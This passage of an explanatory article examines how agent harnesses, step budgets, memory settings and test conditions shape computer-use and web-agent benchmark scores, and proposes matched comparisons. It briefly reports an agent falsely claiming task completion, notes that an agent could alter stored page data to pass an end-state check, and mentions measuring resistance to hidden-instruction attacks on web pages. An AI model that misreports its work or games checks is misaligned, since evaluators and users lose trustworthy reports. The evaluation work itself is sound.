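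A higher step limit doesn't always help much, even on long tasks. OSWorld 2.0 allows 500 steps by default, according to Epoch AI, and awards a partial score for the checkpoints an agent reaches. For GPT-5.5 with batched actions, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists a partial score of 46.7 percent at 150 steps, and *OSWORLD 2.0* gives 49.5 percent at 500. The model fully completed 13.0 percent of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Batching may partly explain this, because each step can hold several actions.

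Evaluators also have to decide whether to grade an attempt that runs out of time or steps. MultiVerse fails an attempt that uses up its 320 model calls, but it reruns one that hits a time limit, which is two hours for a single turn and six for the whole attempt. The Terminal-Bench analysis grades whatever a timed-out agent left behind, and 11.8 percent of its graded timeouts pass. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, reports that a weak model with 7 billion parameters reached its 100-step limit 147 times. In 15 of those attempts it had completed the task correctly but hadn't stopped, so a rule that automatically fails attempts at the limit would have marked all 15 as failures.

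Waiting for a busy server uses no steps, but it does count toward a time limit. χ-Bench allows 1,800 seconds per attempt and counts an attempt as a failure if it runs out of time before reaching a gradable end. Slow responses from the provider could therefore lower the agent's score, even though the harness resends every failed call.

### Why OpenAI's own score was higher

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports 38.1 percent on the original OSWorld for the model behind Operator, compared with 30.5 percent on the OSWorld-Verified board. OpenAI found that the score improved when it allowed more steps. Its run allowed up to 200, twice the highest limit that XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains the benchmark, gave computer-use-preview. But the step limit was only one of several differences between the two evaluations, as OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) and XLANG Lab's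 *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describe.

| | OpenAI's run | XLANG Lab's run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Step budget | 200 | 100 |
| Task set | The original OSWorld | The corrected edition, after about 300 reported problems |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | XLANG Lab's implementation of an Operator agent |
| Computer | A VMware virtual machine, with the dock moved to the right of the screen | A virtual machine on Amazon's cloud |

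OpenAI says moving the dock, the strip of application icons, improved performance slightly. In its prompt, OpenAI also supplied passwords, advised the model to copy and paste text rather than retype it, and explained how to report an impossible task. OpenAI counted one attempt per task, so repeated attempts don't explain its higher score.

The larger budget may account for some of the 7.6-point gap, but the results at 50 and 100 steps give little reason to expect a big gain from another 100. The corrected tasks probably don't explain the gap either, because many of the corrections fixed broken websites or graders that rejected valid solutions, which should have raised scores. The prompt, the harness, the computer and any differences between the two versions of the model remain plausible causes. XLANG Lab checked and calibrated its implementation in preliminary runs, but had to base the agent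 on public examples because Operator's own code wasn't available. The two scores aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

### The column for multiple rollouts

The OSWorld-Verified board has a column that shows whether an agent used several rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. Agent S3, a harness from Simular, has entries of both kinds. In the entries marked "Yes", it makes ten attempts at each task and selects one to submit.

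| Model in Agent S3 | One attempt | Best of ten, as chosen by the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 72.6% |

Ten attempts add about seven points in each case. This resembles the restart example, except that the system makes all ten attempts first and then chooses one without access to the grade. Some benchmarks also report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passes the real grader. In χ-Bench, GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 20.9 percent of tasks on an average attempt and 30.7 percent by pass@3. A product can achieve the higher figure only if it can identify which attempt succeeded.

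A "No" in the column is fairly good evidence against repeated attempts, because the maintainers normally run the submitted agent code themselves. But according to the official page for *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), developers can keep the model's API private, and trusted institutions can submit trajectories from their own runs instead. A private API could generate several replies to each screenshot and return the best one. The column could still correctly read "No", because this hidden retry would happen within a single rollout.

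### Stopping too soon

Extra steps don't help an agent that stops because it wrongly believes it has finished. The main agent in *CURA* failed 71 of 361 desktop tasks, and in 64 of those it claimed to have completed the task. A good checker might have caught these false claims. Six other failures came from running out of steps, and these are the only ones a larger step budget could have prevented. In the remaining failure, the provider's content filter blocked a request, and the harness sent the identical request again, which was also blocked.

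A request for permission can also end an unattended attempt early, as it would in OpenAI's twenty-response loop. OpenAI trained its computer-using model to ask before actions with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email. If an agent could complete 60 percent of tasks but stops to ask in a quarter of all tasks, and those are no harder than the rest, it would score 45 percent, 15 points below an equally able model that didn't stop to ask.

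In its own OSWorld test, OpenAI avoided this by telling the model in the prompt, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." It also told the model not to ask questions on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, but on WebVoyager it gave the model only the original task text. The 38.1 percent score on OSWorld therefore comes from an agent that was told not to ask for confirmation, while the agent Operator's customers used checked with them first.

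Guo and colleagues used automatic replies in SusBench to keep attempts going without changing the agent's instructions. But each reply is another message to the agent and could influence what it does next. Automatic replies and changed instructions may therefore produce different scores, even though both remove the need for a human.

Neither remedy works when the agent needs a fact that only the user knows. MultiVerse provides a simulated user who reveals the missing details only when asked. In the tasks built around missing information, 29.5 percent of attempts ended without any reply from this user, and only 4.7 percent of those succeeded. Among attempts that did get a reply, 50.5 percent succeeded. Asking doesn't explain the whole gap, because the tasks differ in difficulty, but banning questions would have made most of these tasks nearly impossible.

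The harness can also change whether the model asks the user for missing information. On one MultiVerse task, GPT 5.6 Sol asked when it ran in a simple loop. In OpenClaw, a personal-assistant harness whose prompt encourages searching before asking, the model made between 151 and 159 tool calls looking for information that none of the services contained.

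## What the agent remembers between steps

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls. At step 30 of the hotel search, the model can use information about the first hotel's cancellation fee only if the input for that step contains it in some form. The part of the harness that builds the model's context therefore determines what the agent remembers.

The simplest policy is to send the whole history every time, but the input grows quickly. Suppose each page adds $k$ tokens and the harness never removes any. Over $n$ steps, the model reads

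$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. In Enomoto and colleagues' tests, the accessibility tree took about 6,700 tokens per step. If each page adds that many, a 40-step attempt uses about 5.5 million tokens, and the last step alone uses 268,000. Keeping only the five newest pages would cut the total to about 1.3 million. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, a study of memory in long tasks, note another cost, often called context rot: models can get worse at using their input as it grows longer.

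### Ways to handle a long history

Most harnesses use one or more of these methods.

| Method | What the model receives at step 30 | What can go missing | Can the evaluator read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | All earlier pages, actions and replies | Nothing, until the history exceeds the context limit | Yes |
| Drop the oldest turns | The newest turns that fit | Early facts and failed attempts | Yes |
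| Keep notes | Text that the model chose to write down | Anything the model didn't expect to need | Yes |
| Retain private reasoning | The model's earlier reasoning, as well as the visible history | Nothing, but it takes up space | Not with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models |
| Compaction | A shorter version of the history | Details that the short version omits | Not with OpenAI's version |
| Search an outside log | The current page and the results of the agent's searches | Facts the agent doesn't look for | Yes |

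Each method tends to fail differently. If the harness drops the page about the first hotel, the agent may open it again, so repeated visits in a trajectory are a sign of lost history. With notes, the model has to choose what to record before it is clear what will matter. It might write down the price of a room but not the cancellation terms, and then be unable to compare those terms later. Similarly, if compaction removes the word "refundable" from the history, the agent may book a cheaper room that fails the task, and a grader would probably attribute the failure to carelessness by the model.

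### Why private reasoning favours the vendor

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reason privately before they reply. Suppose a model infers at step 12 that a booking site's prices exclude tax, then requests a click on the next hotel. The visible record contains only the click. If the loop discards the reasoning, the model has to infer at step 13 that the prices exclude tax, or it will compare the wrong prices.

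An outside harness can carry this reasoning from one step to the next but can't read it in full, because the vendors don't release the full text. OpenAI lets developers refer to the previous response by its ID or send encrypted reasoning items back with the next request. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each thinking block, and developers return the block unchanged. An evaluator can therefore give the model the same memory as the vendor's product, but only through the vendor's API. The evaluator can't correct the reasoning, summarise it or pass it to another company's model. OpenAI allows reuse only within one model family, so GPT-5.6 can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5.

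Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's API dropped reasoning from earlier turns by default, but with GPT-5.6 it keeps whatever reasoning is available. The twenty-response loop in OpenAI's computer-use guide sends the previous response's ID, so with a GPT-5.6 model it retains reasoning even though the code doesn't request it. A team that upgrades from GPT-5.5 without editing its loop could therefore change the agent's memory along with the model. Each response reports which mode applied, and evaluators should log that field.

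Anthropic's API has changed too. In October 2025, it automatically removed earlier thinking, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. Developers can now choose whether to clear old thinking, old tool results or both.

The way an evaluator shortens the history can also affect which reasoning the agent keeps. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that, on models such as Claude Opus 5.5, a developer's own code can invalidate the thinking in every later turn if it changes an earlier one. Anthropic's server-side tools for shortening a history never invalidate thinking this way. A web harness that deletes old screenshots to save space may therefore lose reasoning that Anthropic's tools would have kept. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API rejects a request with invalidated thinking unless the developer agrees to have that thinking dropped. The API response lists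 the dropped blocks, so the evaluator can at least record the loss.

The evaluator also can't read the result of compaction on OpenAI's servers. When the history passes a length set by the developer, the server replaces much of it with an encrypted item that carries forward the main facts and reasoning. The evaluator can see when this happened, but can't check whether the item includes a detail such as the word "refundable".

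### OpenAI's test of two settings

The best-known evidence on how much these features matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games rather than web tasks. The agent sees each game as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and if it forgets its earlier moves, it has to work out the rules again.

ARC-AGI-3 scores are percentages, but they aren't success rates. If a reference human player completed a level in $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$ actions, the agent's score for the level, in Fox and colleagues' notation, is

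$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. If the human needed 20 actions to complete a level and the agent needs 40, the agent scores 25 percent on that level. If a better memory saves it from repeating experiments and it finishes in 20, it scores 100 percent.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested models in a deliberately generic harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) identified two features of that harness that affected GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see a record of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

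OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API and turned on retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first level.

The 25-point gain came from changing both settings together, and OpenAI didn't publish a score for either one alone. It reports that once the harness retained reasoning, the model spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. The new harness also measured its limit in tokens instead of characters. OpenAI considers this difference minor because most of the text is game grids, and its software turns each grid character into one token.

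Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of this size. When Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same games five times in a different harness, the 95 percent interval around its average score was plus or minus 3.5 points, which implies a spread of roughly four points between single runs.

The rise was large enough to change the apparent order of the leading models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 percent with 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, which uses a different, "semi-private" set of games shown only to the models under test. The two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses, and the sets of games aren't interchangeable. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on them in the official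 harness and 7.8 percent on the leaderboard.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran a newer OpenAI model on the semi-private games in two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a Standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write, with a Provider Adapter, which preserves private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The last column is the Provider Adapter score minus the Standard score.

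| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
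| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the adapter's advantage ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. GPT-6 Astra's score varies greatly with effort level in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, so an evaluator's conclusion about the effect of effort would depend on which one they tested. But the adapter's scores are so close to 100 percent that the games can no longer reveal much difference between effort levels.

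Besides scoring better, the six adapter runs cost $118,336 in total, a little under half of the $240,167 for the Standard runs. On the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens.

In the Standard column, the model scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as it did at "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this odd result. At "none", the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward, while at "low" it thinks privately and the harness discards the thinking. The higher cost at "none" could reflect longer replies, but it could also reflect more moves. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so chance may have contributed. It is also unclear what the "none" setting did in these tests, since OpenAI's public API rejects it for GPT-6 Astra.

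ARC Prize, like OpenAI in its July test, turned on retained reasoning and compaction together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed alone. ARC Prize ran the adapter and documents it in its own public repository, although TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes it as OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize still controlled the loop and handed only part of the history to OpenAI's API, so the result is evidence about memory, not about what happens when a vendor runs the whole loop.

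TNW corrects a misleading comparison that it had published earlier. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 percent, which many readers saw beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. Of the difference between the two published scores, 54.9 points came from the newer model's improvement and 37.2 from changes to the test conditions.

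### A common interface or the vendor's settings

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that every vendor's model gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to preserve. It argues that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. It also wants to avoid crediting a model for ideas that people built into its harness. In its early tests, a custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another.

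OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to work with their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex retain it. A harness that removes that reasoning tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products.

The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but that interface puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others. It keeps only the plans a model writes in its replies, so a model that plans privately loses its plans. GPT-6 Astra's scores show how large the disadvantage can be. OpenAI's proposal avoids this problem and gives its customers a better idea of what they will get. But if every vendor chose its own settings, a ranking would compare their memory systems as well as their models.

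François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general API settings available to all users but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. In a response to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, he conceded that using different settings for different vendors creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder also asks whether the official harness used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it did, the supposedly common interface may have given Opus 5 a better memory than GPT-5.6 Sol.

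ARC Prize now reports both results under separate labels, so readers can use the one that fits their question. The Standard score would be a fairer measure of the model if ARC Prize also tested a version that retained reasoning between steps and changed nothing else.

### An open harness with its own memory

A harness can also score very high without carrying private reasoning from one planning session to the next. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent in an open-source harness, compared with its leaderboard score of 30.16.

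The two scores differ in more than memory. Strands Agents reports results on 25 games, the size of the public set, while the semi-private set behind the leaderboard score has 55. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that a short testing window limited testing to high reasoning effort, and Strands Agents doesn't state its effort level. The Strands harness also gave Opus 5 a command line, text search, file operations and the ability to run scripts, and the model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. It could plan several moves at once, whereas ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes a harness that accepts exactly one action in each structured reply.

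The harness appends every game board and the agent's moves to a text file. When the harness needs new moves, it starts a new agent, which searches the file, runs whatever scripts it needs and writes down its next actions. According to the published code, each new agent starts without the previous one's conversation or private reasoning. Everything that carries over between planning sessions is in the files, where an evaluator can read it.

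Strands Agents took this design from Fox and colleagues, whose experiments give a better idea of how much the log contributes. They ran a coding agent on the public games with and without a complete log of its earlier moves, allowing 500 actions per game. The log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. They then varied the set-up for GPT-5.5.

| Set-up for GPT-5.5 | Average score |
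|---|---|
| No log, and the harness deletes the agent's own files after every call | 19.9% |
| No log, but the agent can keep its own files | 24.0% |
| Full log, but the agent can only read files | 23.1% |
| Full log, with text search | 27.2% |
| Full log, with text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Full log and all tools, but the harness deletes the agent's own files after every call | 40.7% |
| Full log and all tools | 41.2% |

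A complete log helped the agent little when it could only read the log, but much more when it could search and analyse it with code. The agent's own notes raised its score by about four points without the log, but added almost nothing with it. The log also made the agent less dependent on context space. When Fox and colleagues made Codex compact its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, it scored 44.3 percent with the log, which is within the uncertainty of its usual score, while its score without the log fell.

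These results weaken the idea that outside harnesses need the vendor's hidden reasoning to compete. They don't show that a log works as well as retained reasoning, because none of these tests compared the two with the same tools. Tools matter a great deal in these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43 percent on the semi-private games, yet the model reached 24.0 percent on the public games as a coding agent without the log.

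NVIDIA scored 100 percent on the public games with Opus 5 in AVO, its own agent system, which has persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. The company warns against treating the difference from 30 percent as a measure of AVO's contribution, and says its experiment didn't isolate the effect of memory. The same caution applies to the Strands result.

Memory can also last from one attempt to the next. Agno, which makes software for building agents, reports scores of 100 percent on the public games from "warm" runs, in which the agent used what it had learned in earlier runs. Fox and colleagues started each ARC-AGI-3 run with an empty workspace. An evaluator of web agents also needs to check whether agents keep memory between runs, because an agent that has practised on a site isn't taking the same test as one seeing it for the first time.

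### What may carry over to long web tasks

None of these experiments used web tasks. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and aren't as open-ended as the real world. OpenAI says it previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to a harness that dropped reasoning, but it doesn't name the benchmark or give the scores.

In Fox and colleagues' tests, the log made little difference on games where the current board revealed most of the rules. But on a maze game where the agent moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 percent without it. If this pattern holds on the web, memory settings should matter much more for comparing the cancellation terms of a dozen hotels than for filling in a form. A half-completed form shows the agent most of what it needs for the next step, while an agent comparing hotels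 sees only one hotel's terms on the current page.

Forgetting can hurt an agent's score less on websites than in the games. A shopping basket keeps its contents, and an agent that forgets a hotel's terms can open the page again. Reopening the page uses up steps, but it lowers the success rate only if the agent reaches its step limit. On ARC-AGI-3, every unnecessary move can lower the score, and the squaring in the formula makes the loss larger. A setting that triples a game score may therefore raise the success rate on web tasks by much less.

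But web pages can fill the available space sooner than game grids. A game grid has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, a 175,000-token limit holds about 42 grids. The same limit would hold about 26 accessibility trees of the size Enomoto and colleagues measured, or three pages of HTML. A web harness that sends HTML and drops its oldest turns could lose early findings after only a few pages, even in a task that is short compared with the games.

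An evaluator can measure part of this directly with GPT-5.6 models, because one setting in OpenAI's API determines whether the model receives its reasoning from earlier turns. The same open harness can run the same web tasks with and without that reasoning. For the test to work, the harness has to treat each step as a new turn, because the API keeps reasoning within the current turn under either setting.

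## Running a matched comparison on web tasks

To measure what a vendor's whole loop contributes on web tasks, an evaluator has to run the same model in that loop and in an open harness, with the same tasks, browser, budget and grading. Changing one setting in an open harness shows only what that setting contributes. In the steps below, an "arm" means one model in one loop.

1. Fix the task list and every date in it before the first run.
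2. Run each model in its vendor's loop and in one open harness that all the models share.
3. Run all the arms on the same days, in browsers from the same service.
4. Choose one budget to equalise (steps, tokens, time or money) and record the others.
5. Collect the evidence for grading from the browser or the website, not from the agent's own logs.
6. Repeat every attempt, if possible at least three times.
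7. Have people or programs grade the attempts without knowing which arm produced them.
8. Compare the arms task by task.

### Browserbase's 2025 test of three vendors

A test published in October 2025 followed several of these steps. Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, ran models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in Stagehand, its open harness. According to Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents*, each model ran through its public API with the same time limits and browser settings. The step limit was 50 on Online-Mind2Web and 75 on WebVoyager. Google DeepMind adds that the models were given the same tasks on the same websites on the same day, and that people graded the results.

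Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists Browserbase's scores beside figures from leaderboards and the vendors themselves.

| Benchmark and source | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's computer-using model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, leaderboard | 69.0% | – | – | 61.3% (Operator) |
| Online-Mind2Web, Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
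| WebVoyager, vendors' figures | 88.9% | – | – | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager, Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |

Gemini's lead over OpenAI on Online-Mind2Web is 7.7 points on the leaderboard and 21.4 in Stagehand. Browserbase's rows are a reasonable comparison of three vendors' models in one harness. The gap between Browserbase's scores and the other figures is much harder to interpret, because the loop was only one of the things that changed. For Gemini, the differences were these:

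| | Google's own runs | Browserbase's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Google's reference agent | Stagehand |
| Browser service | Anchor | Browserbase |
| WebVoyager tasks | 559, with new dates | One set for all the models, probably all 643 |
| Step limit | Not stated | 50 or 75 |
| Prompt | Google's, edited for Online-Mind2Web | One set of prompts for all the models |
| Grading | Majority vote of three people | Human graders |

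The difference in task sets alone could explain the nine-point gap on WebVoyager. Google DeepMind removed tasks that had become impossible, leaving 559 of the original 643. Browserbase published 3,772 graded attempts, exactly the number four models would produce on all 643 WebVoyager and 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, so it probably counted tasks that Google had dropped. Gemini's 88.9 percent on Google's set equals about 497 of 559 tasks. If it had failed the other 84, it would have scored 77 percent on the full set, slightly less than Browserbase measured.

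Gemini's 3.3-point gap on Online-Mind2Web equals ten tasks. With one run in each set-up, chance could easily produce a gap of seven points in either direction, so these figures are not good evidence that Gemini did better in Google's loop than in Stagehand.

OpenAI's 17-point drop on Online-Mind2Web is too large to attribute to chance. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* reports 42.9 percent for OpenAI's computer-use-preview in Microsoft's own test harness, so two outside teams got similar scores, both well below Operator's 61.3 percent. But Operator's score came from a separate test with different graders. Operator's scores also vary between tests that use the vendor's loop. OpenAI reported 87 percent on the original WebVoyager, while *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) measured 68.6 percent on a revised version. The revision replaced some easy tasks with harder ones, which probably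 accounts for part of the difference. A change of tasks and rules can therefore lower a score by as much as 18 points without any change of loop.

Browserbase also had an interest in the outcome. It describes a partnership in which its browsers helped to "train, evaluate, and deploy" Gemini models, and it had completed over 200 experiment runs in the preceding months. Gemini may have been trained and tested more in these browsers than its rivals, and the harness may have been adjusted more for Gemini. Browserbase published the traces and grades for every run, so others can check individual verdicts, but these records can't show how Claude would have performed after equal preparation.

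These models are now old. Google has since built computer use into its main Flash model (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). A new comparison would have to use the current models, but it would face the same problems.

### Fixing the tasks and their dates

WebVoyager has more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, most of them now in the past. Evaluators have to change these dates, and their choice affects the difficulty. Booking a hotel for next week may take one click in the calendar, while a date eight months away can take eight more. If two teams choose different dates, one agent may need more steps than the other for the same task.

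Akkil and colleagues solve this with templates. Their hotel tasks set the arrival date 20 days after the run and the departure date 24 days after. They also replace "open now" with a stated time, because the difficulty of finding an open shop depends on the time of day. They name the website in the instruction so that an agent can't fall back on a search engine when the site proves difficult.

Task templates that fill in dates produce different text on different days. In a matched test, the evaluator should fill in each template once, then give the same sentence to every arm and the same dates to the grader. Navi-Bench, a benchmark described in Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025), creates each task and its success criteria together at run time.

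When tasks need repair, publishing the changes lets readers check whether the new version is easier. Microsoft did this in May 2026 for WebTailBench, its set of 609 web tasks. It moved expired dates forward, revised the grading rubrics and released a comparison of the old and new text for every task.

Without a fixed list of tasks, even scores from the same company can be impossible to compare. The Stagehand (2026) leaderboard, updated in June, gives Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 42.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59.5 percent, the reverse of their order on both benchmarks in October 2025. The benchmark's name isn't on the leaderboard, and the rows don't seem to cover the same number of tasks. Most of the percentages fit a set of 42 tasks, but the top score of 90.62 percent doesn't. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the order changed because of the software, the websites or the tasks.

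Evaluators should also check that the tasks are still hard enough. Yutori (2026) reports 97.3 percent on Online-Mind2Web for its Navigator n1.5, and the leaderboard that Careerflow hosts lists another agent at 97.7 percent. A model that solves 97 percent of 300 tasks in both loops fails only about nine in each, which is too few to show much about the difference between the loops. A short pilot in the open harness can show whether a task set is hard enough. The evaluator should then freeze the list, because dropping tasks after seeing the results makes it easy to favour one arm by accident.

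### Choosing the arms

With two vendors, the smallest useful design has four arms: model A in A's loop, model B in B's loop, and both models in the same open harness, $o$. Using the earlier notation, the effect of moving model A out of its vendor's loop is

$$S(A,a) - S(A,o) = (H_a - H_o) + (I_{Aa} - I_{Ao})$$

The model's general ability cancels out, leaving noise, the difference in quality between the two loops, and the difference in how well each suits model A. The four arms also support several other comparisons.

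| Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| $S(A,a) - S(A,o)$ | What A's loop adds for model A, compared with the open harness |
| $S(A,o) - S(B,o)$ | The gap between the models in the open harness |
| $S(A,a) - S(B,b)$ | The gap between the two products |
| $[S(A,a) - S(A,o)] - [S(B,b) - S(B,o)]$ | How much more A gains from its own loop than B does |

The evaluator should use the same model version and reasoning setting in both loops, and log the version and setting for each. If the vendor's product offers only a model variant that the API lacks, the first calculation no longer isolates the effect of the loop. A second open harness is worth adding if the budget allows.

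None of the web tests described so far makes the first calculation cleanly, by keeping the model fixed and replacing a vendor-run loop with an open one, though such a study may exist. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) comes close. Anthropic's computer-use agent completed 42.9 percent of the benchmark's 112 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking completed 41.1 percent in the benchmark's own baseline agent and about 35 percent in Browser Use. But the paper doesn't name the Claude model inside Anthropic's agent, and that agent completed only two more tasks than the baseline agent.

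Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, came close to a matched comparison in a different way. They measured how well web agents resist attacks, such as hidden instructions on a page, and ran seven models in six open harness configurations. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks resisted ranged from 42.9 percent in one harness to 83.8 percent in another. They also tested Claude's and Gemini's computer-use systems, but with claude-haiku-4-5 and gemini-3.7-flash, which weren't among the seven models. Running those two models in the open harnesses as well would have completed the comparison, at least for security.

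### The same days and the same browser

Prices, stock and page layouts change from day to day, so the arms should attempt each task as close together in time as possible. Running many browsers at once makes this practical. Browserbase reports fitting about 18 hours of browser time into 20 minutes. It also helps to choose at random which arm starts first. Each arm needs its own account, or one agent could find items that another left in the shopping basket.

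Because some sites block automated visitors, a vendor with a better browser service could score higher without having a better loop. Location also affects scores. Akkil and colleagues note that visitors from the European Union may face cookie banners that others don't see, and that the sports site ESPN shows or hides whole sports depending on the country. They suggest running every agent from one country, through a VPN or a local data centre.

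Some vendor-run loops may work only in the vendor's own browser. The evaluator can still run that arm, but the result reflects both the loop and the browser. If the open harness encountered twice as many CAPTCHAs, the evaluator could not attribute the whole gap to better prompts or memory. Counting blocked pages in each arm shows how serious the problem is.

Every arm also needs the same rule for blocked or broken attempts. Browserbase's *Training computer use models in the real world with Microsoft* describes a test of Fara-7B, Microsoft's small web model, that allowed up to five retries on each task. Microsoft says the retries were for environment errors and that Browserbase's usual WebVoyager scores don't include them. It therefore warns against comparing Fara-7B's 62 percent with those scores, which would include Gemini's 79.9 percent.

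### Which budget to equalise

Two loops rarely use steps, tokens, time and money in the same proportions, so giving them equal amounts of one leaves the others unequal.

| Equal limit on | What the test compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Success within the same number of turns | An agent that batches its actions can do more in each turn |
| Tokens | Success with the same amount of reading and writing | Vendors count tokens differently, and closed loops may not report them all |
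| Time | Success for a user who waits equally long | A slow server counts against the agent |
| Money | Success for the same spending | The result changes when prices do |

The choice of step limit can change the result of the comparison. Microsoft reports that on WebVoyager, Fara-7B took about 16 steps per task and UI-TARS-1.5-7B took about 41. A limit of 30 steps would cut off many of UI-TARS's attempts and far fewer of Fara-7B's.

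nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), a test with 49 tasks on eight websites, shows how time and money can diverge. Browser Use took a median of 24 seconds per task and OpenAI's computer use took 23, so a time limit would treat them almost equally. But their median costs were 9.1 and 3.8 cents. A limit of five cents would stop Browser Use on most tasks and leave OpenAI's agent enough for more than half.

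For a buyer, money or time is usually the better choice, since these are what the buyer spends. A researcher who wants to compare loops over the same number of decisions may prefer steps, and should then record how many actions each step contains. A researcher can also get results for several budgets from one set of runs by setting a generous step limit and calculating afterwards what each arm had completed after 25, 50 and 100 steps. This works only if neither harness shows the model how many steps remain, because a model shown a 25-step limit might have worked differently.

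### Keeping the browser and the evidence outside the loop

The evaluator may not see a closed loop's prompts, reasoning or retries, but can still observe what it does to the website. REAL's harness, for example, opens a browser that the evaluator controls and loads a simulated website in a known starting state. The agent then takes over the session through Playwright, the Chrome DevTools Protocol (an interface for inspecting and controlling Chrome from outside) or a web address. The web address lets a closed system attach to the browser without revealing its code.

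The simulated sites keep their data in the browser's local storage, which survives page changes. When the agent finishes, REAL compares the data before and after the attempt. For a restaurant booking, the check might require the right restaurant, date and number of guests, and the attempt passes only if every item matches. The state check doesn't use the agent's own account of its actions, so both arms face the same test even if one keeps no log.

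This design has some weaknesses. The sites have no CAPTCHAs and don't change between runs, which helps isolate the effect of the loop but makes them less like the real web. Agents that use the DevTools Protocol can also send commands that run code inside the page. Such an agent could in principle alter the stored data without completing the task as a user would, so the evaluator should log these commands.

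An end-state check can also miss failures that its conditions don't cover. In one WindTunnel task, the agent must book an appointment and then cancel it. The published check only tests for two customers in the database, so an agent that made the booking but didn't cancel it could pass.

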